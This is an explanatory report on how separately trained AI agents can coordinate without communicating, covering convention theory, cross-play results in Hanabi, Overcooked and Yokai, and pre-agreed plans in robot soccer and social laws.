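# Agreeing on conventions in advance for AI agents that cannot communicate after deployment

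## What does it mean to agree on a convention before deployment?

A convention agreed before deployment is a rule that developers give their AI agents so that the agents can later act compatibly without exchanging messages. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course. Both swerving right works as well as both swerving left, but if each robot learned its habit in a separate training run, they crash half the time. Research on the problem comes from game theory, the philosophy of social convention, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

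The usual toy example is the lever game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, both earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9.

Two players who had agreed on lever 3 would earn 1. Without an agreement, the nine better levers are indistinguishable, so a player who wants one of them has to pick at random. If both players do this, they match with probability 1/9, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. The odd lever has a slightly lower payoff, but it is unique, and two players who both choose it for that reason earn 0.9. A prior agreement therefore adds 0.1 for players who would have chosen the odd lever anyway, and about 0.89 for players who would not.

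The odd lever is also risky, because it pays nothing if the partner pulls a different lever. Suppose the makers agreed on lever 3, but one agent is unsure whether its partner received the instruction. If the partner pulls lever 3 with probability *p* and the odd lever otherwise, lever 3 pays *p* on average and the odd lever pays 0.9 × (1 − *p*). Lever 3 is the better choice when *p* exceeds 9/19, or about 0.47. The value of the agreement therefore depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

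### Conventions and common payoffs

Those mutual expectations are at the centre of the best-known account of convention, which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out in full. Lewis starts from a coordination problem, a situation in which people can fit their actions together for mutual benefit in more than one way. A regular way of behaving in such a recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

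- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants universal conformity, provided that all but at most one person conform;
- some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if people had been following it instead.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

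"Pull lever 3" fits the definition because lever 4 would have worked just as well. A convention is arbitrary because it meets this condition. The odd lever also strictly meets the definition, which seems slightly wrong, since two players could choose it without ever having met. Some philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely a solution is to emerge. On their view, lever 3 is much more arbitrary than the odd lever, and the more arbitrary a solution is, the more the players need to agree on it beforehand.

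For Lewis, a convention can exist without an agreement. He was influenced by David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without speaking. Agents that train together similarly develop shared habits that nobody wrote down. Lewis's common-knowledge condition is harder to meet when agents come from different developers, who can inspect their own agents but perhaps not their partners'. Critics such as Ken Binmore have attacked that condition, and the lever game gives them some support, because an agent there has reason to pull lever 3 if it thinks its partner is about as likely as not to do so.

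The lever game is also a common-payoff game, in which all agents receive the same reward and their only problem is to act compatibly. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such games with two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's zero-sum example, an AI expects a payoff of 3 against a competent human and gets 7 when the human blunders, because an opponent's surprises can only help an agent that planned for the worst. In its common-payoff example, the AI aims for 8, but the human fails to play the matching part and both get 1, so a partner's surprises can ruin a good plan. This is one reason the methods that produced champion programs for chess, Go and poker do not carry over directly to teamwork.

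### The formal model

Most of the research describes these situations with a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In plain words, a team acts in a world that no member sees completely. Each agent chooses its own actions from what it has seen and done so far, and the team receives a single reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the present actions. In the version that Treutlein and colleagues use, the parts are:

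- a set of agents, numbered 1 to *N*;
- a set of states, with a probability for each being the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one choice from every agent makes up a joint action;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given state and joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a reward for each combination of state and joint action, the same for all agents;
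- a horizon, which is the time step at which the episode ends.

The lever game is about the smallest possible case, with one state, ten actions for each player, nothing to observe and a single step.

The model has no separate channel for messages, so one agent can signal to another only through actions whose effects the other can observe. A convention can specify what these signals mean, as well as which actions to take.

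An agent's local policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of that agent's observations and actions. A joint policy π combines the local policies of all the agents into a complete set of instructions for the team. Its expected total reward, *J*(π), is the self-play score, which measures how well the agents do with the partners they were trained or generated with.

Now let two developers, A and B, each produce a joint policy for a two-player game. Write A₁ for the part that A's policy assigns to player 1, and so on. The cross-play score, in the form that Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, give it, is

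½ [ *J*(A₁, B₂) + *J*(B₁, A₂) ].

The formula averages over both seatings because the two roles may differ. If A's agents always pull lever 3 and B's always pull lever 7, each policy has a self-play score of 1 and their cross-play score is 0. The cross-play score can be negative if a mismatch is penalized. Muglich and colleagues imagine two chess players who greet each other with a handshake or a fist bump, earning 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. A team of hand-shakers and a team of fist-bumpers each score 1 in self-play, but a hand-shaker paired with a fist-bumper scores −1.

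A training rule is a general procedure that turns any problem description into a joint policy. Training usually involves chance, and the seed is the number that starts off the random choices. Inter-seed cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of the same training rule that differ only in their seed. If each run settles on one of the nine better levers, all equally likely, the rule's self-play score is 1 and its expected inter-seed cross-play score is 0.11. Hu and colleagues introduced this test as an easy substitute for pairing agents with real strangers. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that a good result is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers. If a rule's own runs clash, its agents are unlikely to work well with anyone else's, but runs that work well together share an origin that a stranger's agent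 does not.

### What developers can share

Developers might settle several things beforehand that fall between a complete plan and no contact at all. The table runs from most to least prior agreement.

| What the developers share | What it might be in the lever game | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan (a joint policy) | Both agents carry the instruction "pull lever 3" | 1 |
| A seed | Both agents feed one random number into the same procedure for picking among the nine | 1 |
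| A tie-breaking rule | "Among equally good levers, take the lowest number" | 1 |
| A written convention | A sentence of advice about ties, which each agent interprets for itself | Up to 1, if both read it alike |
| A training rule | Each developer trains an agent separately by the same general method | About 0.11 or 0.9, depending on the method |
| Nothing | Each agent guesses what an unknown partner will do | Depends on the partner |

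The order is rough. A seed is just a number, useless without a shared procedure that takes it as input. But with identical training code and inputs, it can reproduce a whole plan, so it ranks high. A written convention can be as short as a sentence or as long as a manual. Players of the card game Hanabi have a long one, the H-Group conventions, and Chirra and colleagues gave part of it to language-model agents.

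The upper rows also assume that both agents number the levers the same way, which is an easily overlooked part of most agreements. In Hu and colleagues' version, the agents know the payoffs but have no common names for the levers, so "lever 3" may mean a different lever to each agent, and a shared seed could lead them to choose different levers. Treutlein and colleagues later formalised this label-free setting and worked out the best result any common method can achieve in it, which is 0.9 for the lever game.

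Zero-shot coordination is the problem of making separately produced agents coordinate at their first meeting when their makers may share only a general method. It belongs in the training-rule row. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule designers should all adopt if their agents will meet in situations nobody can list in advance, such as cars from rival firms in unfamiliar traffic. Their answer, other-play, trains agents to avoid arbitrary choices between equivalent options. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows developers to agree on a learning rule that is not specific to any game, but not to share policies.

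The normal terms forbid developers from agreeing on a seed, as Muglich and colleagues state explicitly. They also forbid a rule built around one particular problem, because a "training rule" that always returned a certain policy for a certain game would amount to a complete plan. Treutlein and colleagues would also bar shared parameters and shared code, so that developers could share only high-level ideas. They think an arbitrary tie-breaking rule goes against the spirit of the problem, but grant that it may be a practical solution where a central authority can recommend one to everybody.

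Researchers chose these restrictions largely because they want agents that can work with people they have never met. Two companies that know their agents will meet are free to exchange a file. Chirra and colleagues observe that people often agree on something before they start, as when players in a casual soccer game decide who will go in goal. They therefore loosen the restrictions, extending zero-shot coordination to include conventions written in ordinary language. In the newest work, "zero-shot coordination" can thus cover two rows of the table.

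Ad hoc teamwork, which belongs in the bottom row, is the problem of making one agent useful to teammates that were not designed to work with it, for instance a robot that joins an existing soccer team. The agent typically has to learn what its teammates are like while it plays with them, and it cannot assume that they have prepared for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues show that even in the lever game, the best choice depends on what the partner's maker assumed, although the game's payoffs stay the same. With partners that came out of self-play, each fixed on one of the nine better levers, the agent can do no better than pick one of those levers, for an expected payoff of 0.11. The odd lever would earn it nothing. With partners prepared for zero-shot coordination, the odd lever earns 0.9.

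### Copies and strangers

When the agents are copies of one model, the developer can put the same plan, seed or text into every copy it deploys. Developers of different agents have to decide what to reveal to each other and then trust that both sides implemented the convention.

Copies of a model do not automatically behave alike, however, because they may receive differently worded instructions or play different roles, and a language model's output usually involves some chance. Hayler and colleagues therefore distinguish a model paired with itself, two programs that one model wrote on separate occasions, and two different models. They found that two instances of one model could choose incompatible actions even when their prompts differed only in the assigned role. Chirra and colleagues gave their copies little in common beyond the model and its tools. Each run began in a fresh session with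 its own wording of the task and no access to the other runs, so that a convention that depended on identical prompts would fail. They then ran a separate test that paired agents built on models from different companies.

### Coordination and commitment

The points above concern whether agents' choices match. Commitment is a separate question of whether each agent will keep an agreement when it could gain by breaking it. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate the difference.

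In one example, a telephone call drops and someone must ring back. The one who rings pays for the call and gets a payoff of 1, the one who waits gets 2, and if both ring or both wait they get nothing. Each would prefer a rule that makes the other person pay. But once they have settled on either rule, such as that the original caller rings back, neither gains by breaking it alone, because then both would ring or both would wait.

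The other example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. An agreement to cooperate is not self-enforcing here, because a player who expects the other to keep it does better by breaking it. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call situations in which rewards are individual and interests partly conflict "mixed-motive", and note that agents in them must judge whom they can trust to keep an agreement. This problem does not arise in common-payoff games, because all players receive the same reward. Results from those games show how well agents can coordinate, but not whether the agents of competing firms would keep an agreement once it was against the interests of one of them.

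### Three test games

Much of the experimental evidence comes from three cooperative games that are harder than pulling levers.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and recovers one by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses a life whenever someone plays a card out of order. The game ends when the team has lost all three lives, when the stacks are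 complete, or after a last round of turns once the deck runs out.

A game allows at most 29 hints, too few to tell players the colour and rank of every card they need to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. A player told only that a card is red may conclude that it is ready to play, since a teammate would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. The maximum score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but much of the earlier research counted the cards played up to that point, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

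Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game, puts two cooks in a small kitchen on a grid. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with what is in front of it. Episodes in the original experiments lasted 400 steps. The floor plan is what makes the game difficult. In one of the five layouts the cooks easily block each other's way, in another neither can complete a soup alone, and in a third passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them round. A newer version, Overcooked V2, adds kitchens where the partners must form a convention during play.

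In Yokai, players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turns the game into a benchmark, with either sixteen cards in four colours or nine cards in three. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card while keeping all the cards connected, and then either turns up a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint card shows one or more colours, and players can no longer move or inspect a card once it has a hint on it. A player may place a hint on a card whose colour the hint doesn't show, whereas Hanabi's rules require hints to be true.

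Instead of looking at cards, a player may declare the game over. If every colour then forms a single connected group, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned up but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint, and loses 1 for each wrong one. If any colour is still scattered, the team earns none of these points and takes a small penalty. The large rewards therefore go to teams that stop early, before anyone has seen the whole board, which requires a player to interpret a partner's moves. When a partner looks at a card and slides it next to a blue one, the move probably means that the card is blue, if both players use moves that way.

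## What happens when agents are trained separately and nothing is agreed?

The usual way to train a cooperative team is self-play. One learning program controls all the players, runs many games, and changes their behaviour to raise the shared reward. These agents often play very well with each other, but with agents from a second run of the same program they can score worse than if they had done nothing. This happens because self-play rewards a team for having a convention, whether or not anyone else uses it.

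### How a private convention forms

The two robots on a collision course start training from random settings, so in one run each might happen to swerve right 51% of the time. A robot that swerves right then avoids a crash in 51% of encounters, and one that swerves left does so in 49%. The learning program makes the more successful action slightly more common in both robots, which makes that action even more successful, until both always swerve right. In another run the initial imbalance favours left, and the same process produces two robots that always swerve left. Both teams have perfect self-play scores, but neither has met a robot that always swerves the other way.

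Signals develop in the same way, except that the players must learn two habits, giving the signal and responding to it. Early in Hanabi training, the players hint and play almost at random. Suppose one hints red, the other happens to play its second card, and the card scores. Training then makes both actions more likely. Once the partner often responds to "red" by playing its second card, the first player learns to give that hint more often when the second card would score. In a separate run, the first lucky sequence may connect the red hint with a discard instead.

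*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show how much payoff agents can lose when they are trained separately and agree on nothing. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
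|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Pick 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Pick 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Action 3 is a safe fallback because it earns 1 whatever the partner does, though a successful match earns 2. If the partner picks action 1 with probability *p* and action 2 with probability *q*, action 1 earns 1 + *p* − 3*q* on average. Training therefore favours action 1 over action 3 once the partner picks action 1 more than three times as often as action 2. The best self-play teams either always pick action 1 or always pick action 2, and earn 2. A player from one kind of team earns −2 with a player from the other. In a large population split evenly between the two kinds, randomly paired players earn 0 on average, whereas they would each earn 1 by picking action 3.

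### Twelve Hanabi agents and twenty people

Hu and colleagues measured how well separately trained agents play together in two-player Hanabi. They trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then one of the strongest self-play methods for the game, using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. Leaving out the worst agent raised the lower average only to 3.02.

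To see what had gone wrong, the researchers counted how agents responded to each hint over 1,000 self-play games. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". A hint meant to prompt a discard could therefore make the team lose a life, and the partner had no way to catch the mistake because it could not see its own cards.

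The cross-play score of 2.52 is an extreme case. When Hu and colleagues also trained the agents to predict which of their cards were playable, the agents scored 24.09 in self-play and their cross-play score rose to 17.65. Chirra and colleagues tested agents trained with independent PPO, another standard algorithm, and found scores of 24.53 in self-play and 15.63 in cross-play. The size of the loss depends heavily on the learning method, but it exceeds six points in both of these milder cases.

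Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a self-play agent and was told nothing about its strategy. The pairs averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. That average includes points for cards played before the last life was lost. The published rule scores such games as zero, so only three of the twenty games would have counted and the average could not have exceeded 3.75.

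The same people, playing the same decks, averaged 15.75 with an agent whose training discouraged arbitrary conventions, and lost all their lives in 45% of games, so weak human play does not explain the result. Twenty games is a small sample, and playing one game each gave people little time to learn the agent's habits, so the results apply to first meetings.

### Newer games

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, designed kitchens in which one cook can see which of two dishes to make and the other needs to know. They trained ten self-play teams for each kitchen, then paired cooks from different teams.

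| Kitchen | How the informed cook can help, apart from private signals | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | Press a button that displays the recipe, for a fee | 154 | −55 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | The same | 164 | −12 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | No button, but the cooks learn whether a delivery was correct | 145 | −81 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | The same | 194 | −30 |
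| Demo Cook Simple | Put a correct ingredient in the pot | 172 | 36 |
| Demo Cook Wide | The same | 195 | 40 |

A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Gessler and colleagues added the penalty because a cook could otherwise ignore its partner and alternate between the two dishes. With the penalty, this strategy earns 0 on average, as does delivering nothing. A score of −55 therefore means wrong dishes outnumbered right ones by nearly three per episode, ignoring any points lost for pressing the button. The cooks were still delivering dishes, but one was acting on signals it misread.

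Recordings of the games show that self-play teams had settled on codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger, some cooks stalled and others repeatedly delivered the wrong dish. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens they could have used the button, but in training a private code had served the same purpose without any penalty. Scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 124 around the mean of −55, which suggests that some pairs happened to share a code. Strangers did better in the Demo Cook kitchens, probably because an onion in the pot is itself evidence that the recipe needs onions. These scores are for ordinary self-play. Chirra and colleagues' language-model agents have since scored at least 120 in all six kitchens when paired across independent runs.

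In Yokai, the problem appears when players must decide whether they know enough to stop. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained twelve self-play teams on the two-player, nine-card game. They kept displaying every card an agent had seen, so that forgetting could not explain failures. The teams averaged 7.5 points with their own partners and 1.6 with agents from other teams. A cautious pair that placed every hint correctly and never stopped early would get 4 points.

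The agents stopped early in 89% of games with their own partners, and had grouped the cards correctly in 92% of those. With strangers, they stopped early in 35% of games and were right in half of those. A lost game scores below zero because the team loses a point for each colour still scattered, for each wrong hint, and for having stopped early. The 1.6 average therefore combines some good wins with many small losses. In the three-player game, the average fell from 7.8 to 0.2.

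### What the gap measures

Incompatible conventions can cause a difference between self-play and cross-play scores, but Gessler and colleagues point out that it can also come from poor learning, or from agents that cannot handle unfamiliar situations. An agreement made before deployment would help with the conventions, but it would do little for an agent that plays badly or freezes when its partner puts a plate in an unusual place.

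Lack of skill is the easiest to check, because it lowers the self-play score as well. Hu and colleagues' agents scored almost 24 points out of 25 in self-play, so they clearly did not lack skill. The self-play score also helps in interpreting a small gap, which can mean that the agents learned nothing. On the sixteen-card version of Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' self-play teams scored 0.0 both with their own partners and with strangers.

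Failures caused by unfamiliar situations are harder to tell apart from failures caused by mismatched conventions. Gessler and colleagues show the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb lights up and guesses the animal. The players need no convention, because the bulb reveals the answer whichever button Alice presses. Yet after ten pairs were trained in self-play, Bob often failed with a new Alice, because his own Alice had used only certain buttons and he had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

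The same weakness accounts for much of the gap in the original Overcooked, where both cooks can see everything. Gessler and colleagues collected positions from games between separately trained cooks, then started further self-play from those positions. The cooks never trained with a stranger, so they could not develop a shared code with one, but they practised in the kind of situation a stranger creates.

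| Original kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Varied starting positions: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In Forced Coordination the gap almost disappears. This fits a finding in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) that self-play runs in that kitchen tend to converge on a single strategy. The cooks had compatible plans but could not cope with small differences in how a partner carried them out. Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit allow several solutions. Cross-play scores more than doubled in both, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly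 tests how well agents handle unfamiliar positions. That seems right for Forced Coordination but somewhat too strong for Coordination Ring. The method also had an advantage that a real developer may lack, because the practice positions came from games with the same partners the cooks would later meet.

Training from varied starting positions helped much less in OvercookedV2. Cross-play scores rose from −55 to −17 in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen and from −81 to −55 in the simple Test-Time kitchen, still far below the self-play scores of 156 and 161. In the Grounded Coordination Ring, they did not improve. Training from more positions cannot teach an agent what an unfamiliar partner means by placing an onion on the counter, so most of the gap in these kitchens probably does come from incompatible conventions.

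In Hanabi the two causes, misread hints and unfamiliar positions, are harder to separate. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained agents to respond to one fixed partner. With that partner, the agents lost all their lives in 0.4% of games. With the equivalent partners from other training runs, the figure was about 20%, though it varied greatly. In over 90% of these failures, the agent rated the fatal play as good and the harmless alternatives as bad. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were in situations outside their training. But a misread hint would also make a bad card look playable, and a team that misreads a hint soon reaches positions that neither player has practised.

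### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Good inter-seed cross-play is necessary for coordinating with strangers but does not guarantee it. For their human test, Hu and colleagues chose a published self-play model because it had good cross-play, rather than using one of the twelve agents that had averaged 2.52. The model scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but averaged 9.15 with people.

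Separately trained agents from the same method can score fairly well together and still share habits that outsiders lack, or disagree about signals they seldom use. Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four Hanabi agents, in which every agent played with the rest of its group. The two groups used colour hints in very different ways, but they gave so few that this hardly affected the score, which averaged about 23.5 within each group and 20 across them.

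Cui and colleagues trained an agent to rely on colour hints by giving it extra reward for them early in training. They paired it with agents that mostly hint card ranks, which were trained with a method meant to improve coordination with strangers. The rank-hinting agents scored 21.77 when paired with each other from separate training runs, but only 4.05 with the colour-hinting agent and 8.55 with an agent trained to copy moves from about 209,000 games between people.

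Agents that cooperate almost perfectly with agents from other training runs may still do poorly with other kinds of partners. Forkel and colleagues found that keeping agents' choices more random during training almost eliminates the inter-seed gap in Hanabi, which is the drop in score when agents play with partners from other runs. When Chirra and colleagues tested such agents, their inter-seed score was 24.43, against 15.63 for the ordinary version. With bots trained on human games, however, they averaged 11.64, against 13.60 for the ordinary version. That drop could be chance, but there was no sign of the nearly nine-point gain seen between runs. Agents trained with another method had a slightly lower inter-seed score, 23.76, but scored 19.70 with the same bots.

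Inter-seed tests may be more reliable when developers share a method but write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 versions of one training method for Yokai, varying details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version and discarded the eleven versions whose self-play score was below 5. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. For this method and game, changing the code details lowered scores no more than changing the seed did. But all the versions came from one research team, and developers working separately from a written description might also interpret the method differently.

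## How does a complete plan agreed beforehand work?

Separately trained agents misread each other because each team develops its own conventions during training. Developers who control a whole team can avoid this by writing one plan and giving it to every agent. One of the most detailed examples comes from robot soccer. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) calls such a plan a locker-room agreement because the players agree on it while they can still communicate freely.

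Stone and Veloso's players were programs in a soccer simulator, eleven to a side, each with a limited and noisy view of the field. Before the match and at half-time, they could share anything. During play, all 22 players used a single channel, and each could receive at most one message every 200 milliseconds. If every player sent messages as fast as possible, each would receive only one in 42. Stone and Veloso therefore designed the players to keep acting whether or not a message arrived, so much of their plan would also suit agents with no channel.

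### The parts of a locker-room agreement

A role is a job, such as left midfielder, that any player can fill. Each role has a home position, a range around it within which the player may choose where to stand, and a wider limit beyond which the player no longer counts as filling the role.

A formation is a set of roles, one for each player. Soccer formations list the numbers of defenders, midfielders and forwards, so 4-4-2 means four, four and two, plus a goalkeeper. The agreement defines several formations, says which player starts in which role, and gives triggers for changing formation. In competition, the team used this rule:

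- if it is losing by at least as many goals as there are minutes left, it switches to the attacking 3-3-4;
- if it is winning by at least that many, it switches to the defensive 8-2-0;
- otherwise it plays 4-4-2.

A team that is two goals behind therefore starts attacking with two minutes left. Nobody has to announce the change, because each player can track the score and time for itself.

Every player also has a unique number, which helps when the players would otherwise all do the same thing. For example, if one player asks where everybody is, simultaneous answers would drown each other out. Each player therefore waits for a time it calculates from its own number and the asker's. When player 6 asks, player 7 answers at once, player 5 after 0.2 seconds, player 8 after 0.4 and player 4 after 0.6. In 50 trials, an average of 8.1 out of ten answers got through, compared with one when everybody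 answered immediately.

Finally, the agreement ranks the positions within each part of the team, such as the defence, and players normally switch only to a more important position than their own. It also ranks roles, which helps to settle disagreements about the formation. Messages include the formation that the sender believes the team is using and the time the team adopted it. If two players disagree, they use the more recent formation, or, if the times are equal, the one reported by the player in the higher-ranked role.

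### A corner kick, step by step

A set play is a plan for a situation that keeps coming up, such as a kickoff or a corner kick. The corner kick in Stone and Veloso's paper has five special roles, each with a place to stand and something to do when the ball arrives. It works as follows:

1. The referee announces the corner to all the players, which is the trigger.
2. Each player looks up the set play and the home positions in the current formation.
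3. Each player works out which assignment of players to the five roles needs the least total movement.
4. The players go to their places, and the one at the corner kicks the ball to a teammate, who passes or shoots.
5. Players return to their normal roles after kicking the ball, or after a fixed time if it never reaches them.

The third step is the one that replaces discussion. Suppose, to keep the example small, that the set play has only two roles and that the home positions are these distances away:

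| | To the corner | To the spot in front of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right forward | 23 m | 14 m |
| Right midfielder | 36 m | 34 m |

The forward is closer than the midfielder to both the corner and the goal, so a rule that sent the nearest player to each would assign the forward to both. The midfielder takes the corner and the forward takes the goal because this requires 50 metres of movement in total, while the reverse requires 57.

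The players use the home positions in the plan rather than the places where they are standing, so each can get the same answer without seeing the others. However, they must also agree on the current formation. If one player thinks the team is playing 4-4-2 and another thinks 3-3-4, they use different home positions and may run to the same spot.

The plan allows for some mistakes. The play can go ahead with any one role empty except the kicker's, and a special procedure makes sure somebody fills that role. One of the five players waits only in case a pass or shot goes astray.

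### Results on the field

Stone and Veloso tested two parts of the agreement against a team with fixed positions and no set plays. Each version played 38 ten-minute games.

| Version | Won–drawn–lost | Goals | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible positions and set plays | 34–3–1 | 223–82 | 3.7 |
| Flexible positions only | 26–6–6 | 157–87 | 1.8 |
| Set plays only | 28–5–5 | 187–108 | 2.1 |

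Set plays and flexible positions helped by similar amounts, and using both helped nearly as much as the sum of their separate benefits. The opponents also had a plan, since they played the same 4-4-2 formation and otherwise behaved identically. The experiment therefore shows the value of a richer plan over a rigid one, but doesn't show the value of having a plan at all. The set plays are the clearest evidence for agreeing in advance, because flexible positions might have helped even without an agreement by letting a player adjust to where the ball is.

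The researchers played six formations against each other, with 24 games for each pairing, but did not directly test the rule for switching between formations. Games involving 8-2-0 averaged about two goals and games involving 3-3-4 almost five, so it makes sense for a leading team to choose 8-2-0 and a losing team 3-3-4.

At the 1997 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, the researchers' team, CMUnited-97, finished fourth out of 29 in the simulator league. It won five of its seven games and outscored its opponents 62–14, according to the paper's list of results, though the abstract gives 67–9 over six games. One win was 6–0 against the researchers' second entry, which lacked flexible positions and set plays but had won its first four games by a combined 49–4.

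In the semi-final, CMUnited-97 lost 6–0 to the eventual champions, AT-Humboldt, who had found a way to kick the ball harder than any other team. Stone and Veloso had seen the danger and changed the agreement before the game so that their team would start defensively. They think this kept the score down, but better coordination could not stop the shots.

Messages are still scarce in some newer competitions. *B-Human 2022* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2023) describes how the winning team of physical robots at RoboCup 2022 played more cooperatively with less communication and won its seven games by a combined 48–0. Each robot had to judge whether a message was worth sending (University of Bremen, *In a class of its own*, 2022).

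### Are predetermined plans too rigid?

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), argues that preplanned coordination fails in complicated and changing environments. His evidence comes from AI pilots flying simulated attack helicopters for military training. Carefully written plans worked with two or three pilots, but as the teams and missions grew, the plans failed in ways nobody had expected:

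- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position.
- Only a scout reached the holding area. It scouted the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed.

The developers first added a special rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing, and the rules were hard to reuse in other settings. Tambe's solution was STEAM, a program that gives agents general rules of teamwork. The agents commit to goals jointly, monitor each other's progress, reorganise when one of them fails, and communicate when their beliefs about the mission might otherwise diverge.

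Stone and Veloso reply that a predetermined plan can be flexible if it assigns tasks to roles rather than to particular players and specifies when to change roles and formations. This answers part of the criticism, because if a defender chases the ball upfield, a teammate can take over the more important position. Every set-play role also has a time limit, so no player waits indefinitely for the ball. A time limit would also have helped the company waiting for its crashed scout.

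But someone has to think of the time limit beforehand and decide what the company should do when it expires. A time limit would not have stopped the commander from flying home alone. The plan is flexible only in ways its writers foresaw. Situations are easier to foresee in soccer, where the same ones recur and a referee announces many of them. Mistakes also do less harm in soccer than they would in some helicopter teams. Stone and Veloso say that it is no disaster if players briefly follow different strategies.

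Their experiments cannot settle the argument, because they did not compare the plan with a team that reasons about teamwork as it plays. The closest comparison was the 1997 third-place game, which CMUnited-97 lost 2–1 in overtime to Tambe's team, ISIS. CMUnited-97 had scored first, from a corner-kick set play. One close game between teams that differed in many ways is weak evidence for either side. STEAM also relies on messages, so agents that cannot communicate after deployment could use only part of it.

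### Social laws

Agents that pursue separate goals may not need a joint plan, as long as they stay out of each other's way. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for all of them, and negotiating at every encounter would waste time. A law that every robot keeps to the right of the path would prevent head-on collisions without central planning or negotiation.

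In their formal model, a social law is a list of actions, each with the conditions under which it is forbidden. The designers choose a set of important states, such as being at each delivery point. The law is useful if an agent that obeys it can always get from any important state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law can fail this test by letting agents block each other or by forbidding actions that an agent needs to reach its goal. Forbidding all movement, for instance, would prevent collisions, but no agent could get from one delivery point to another.

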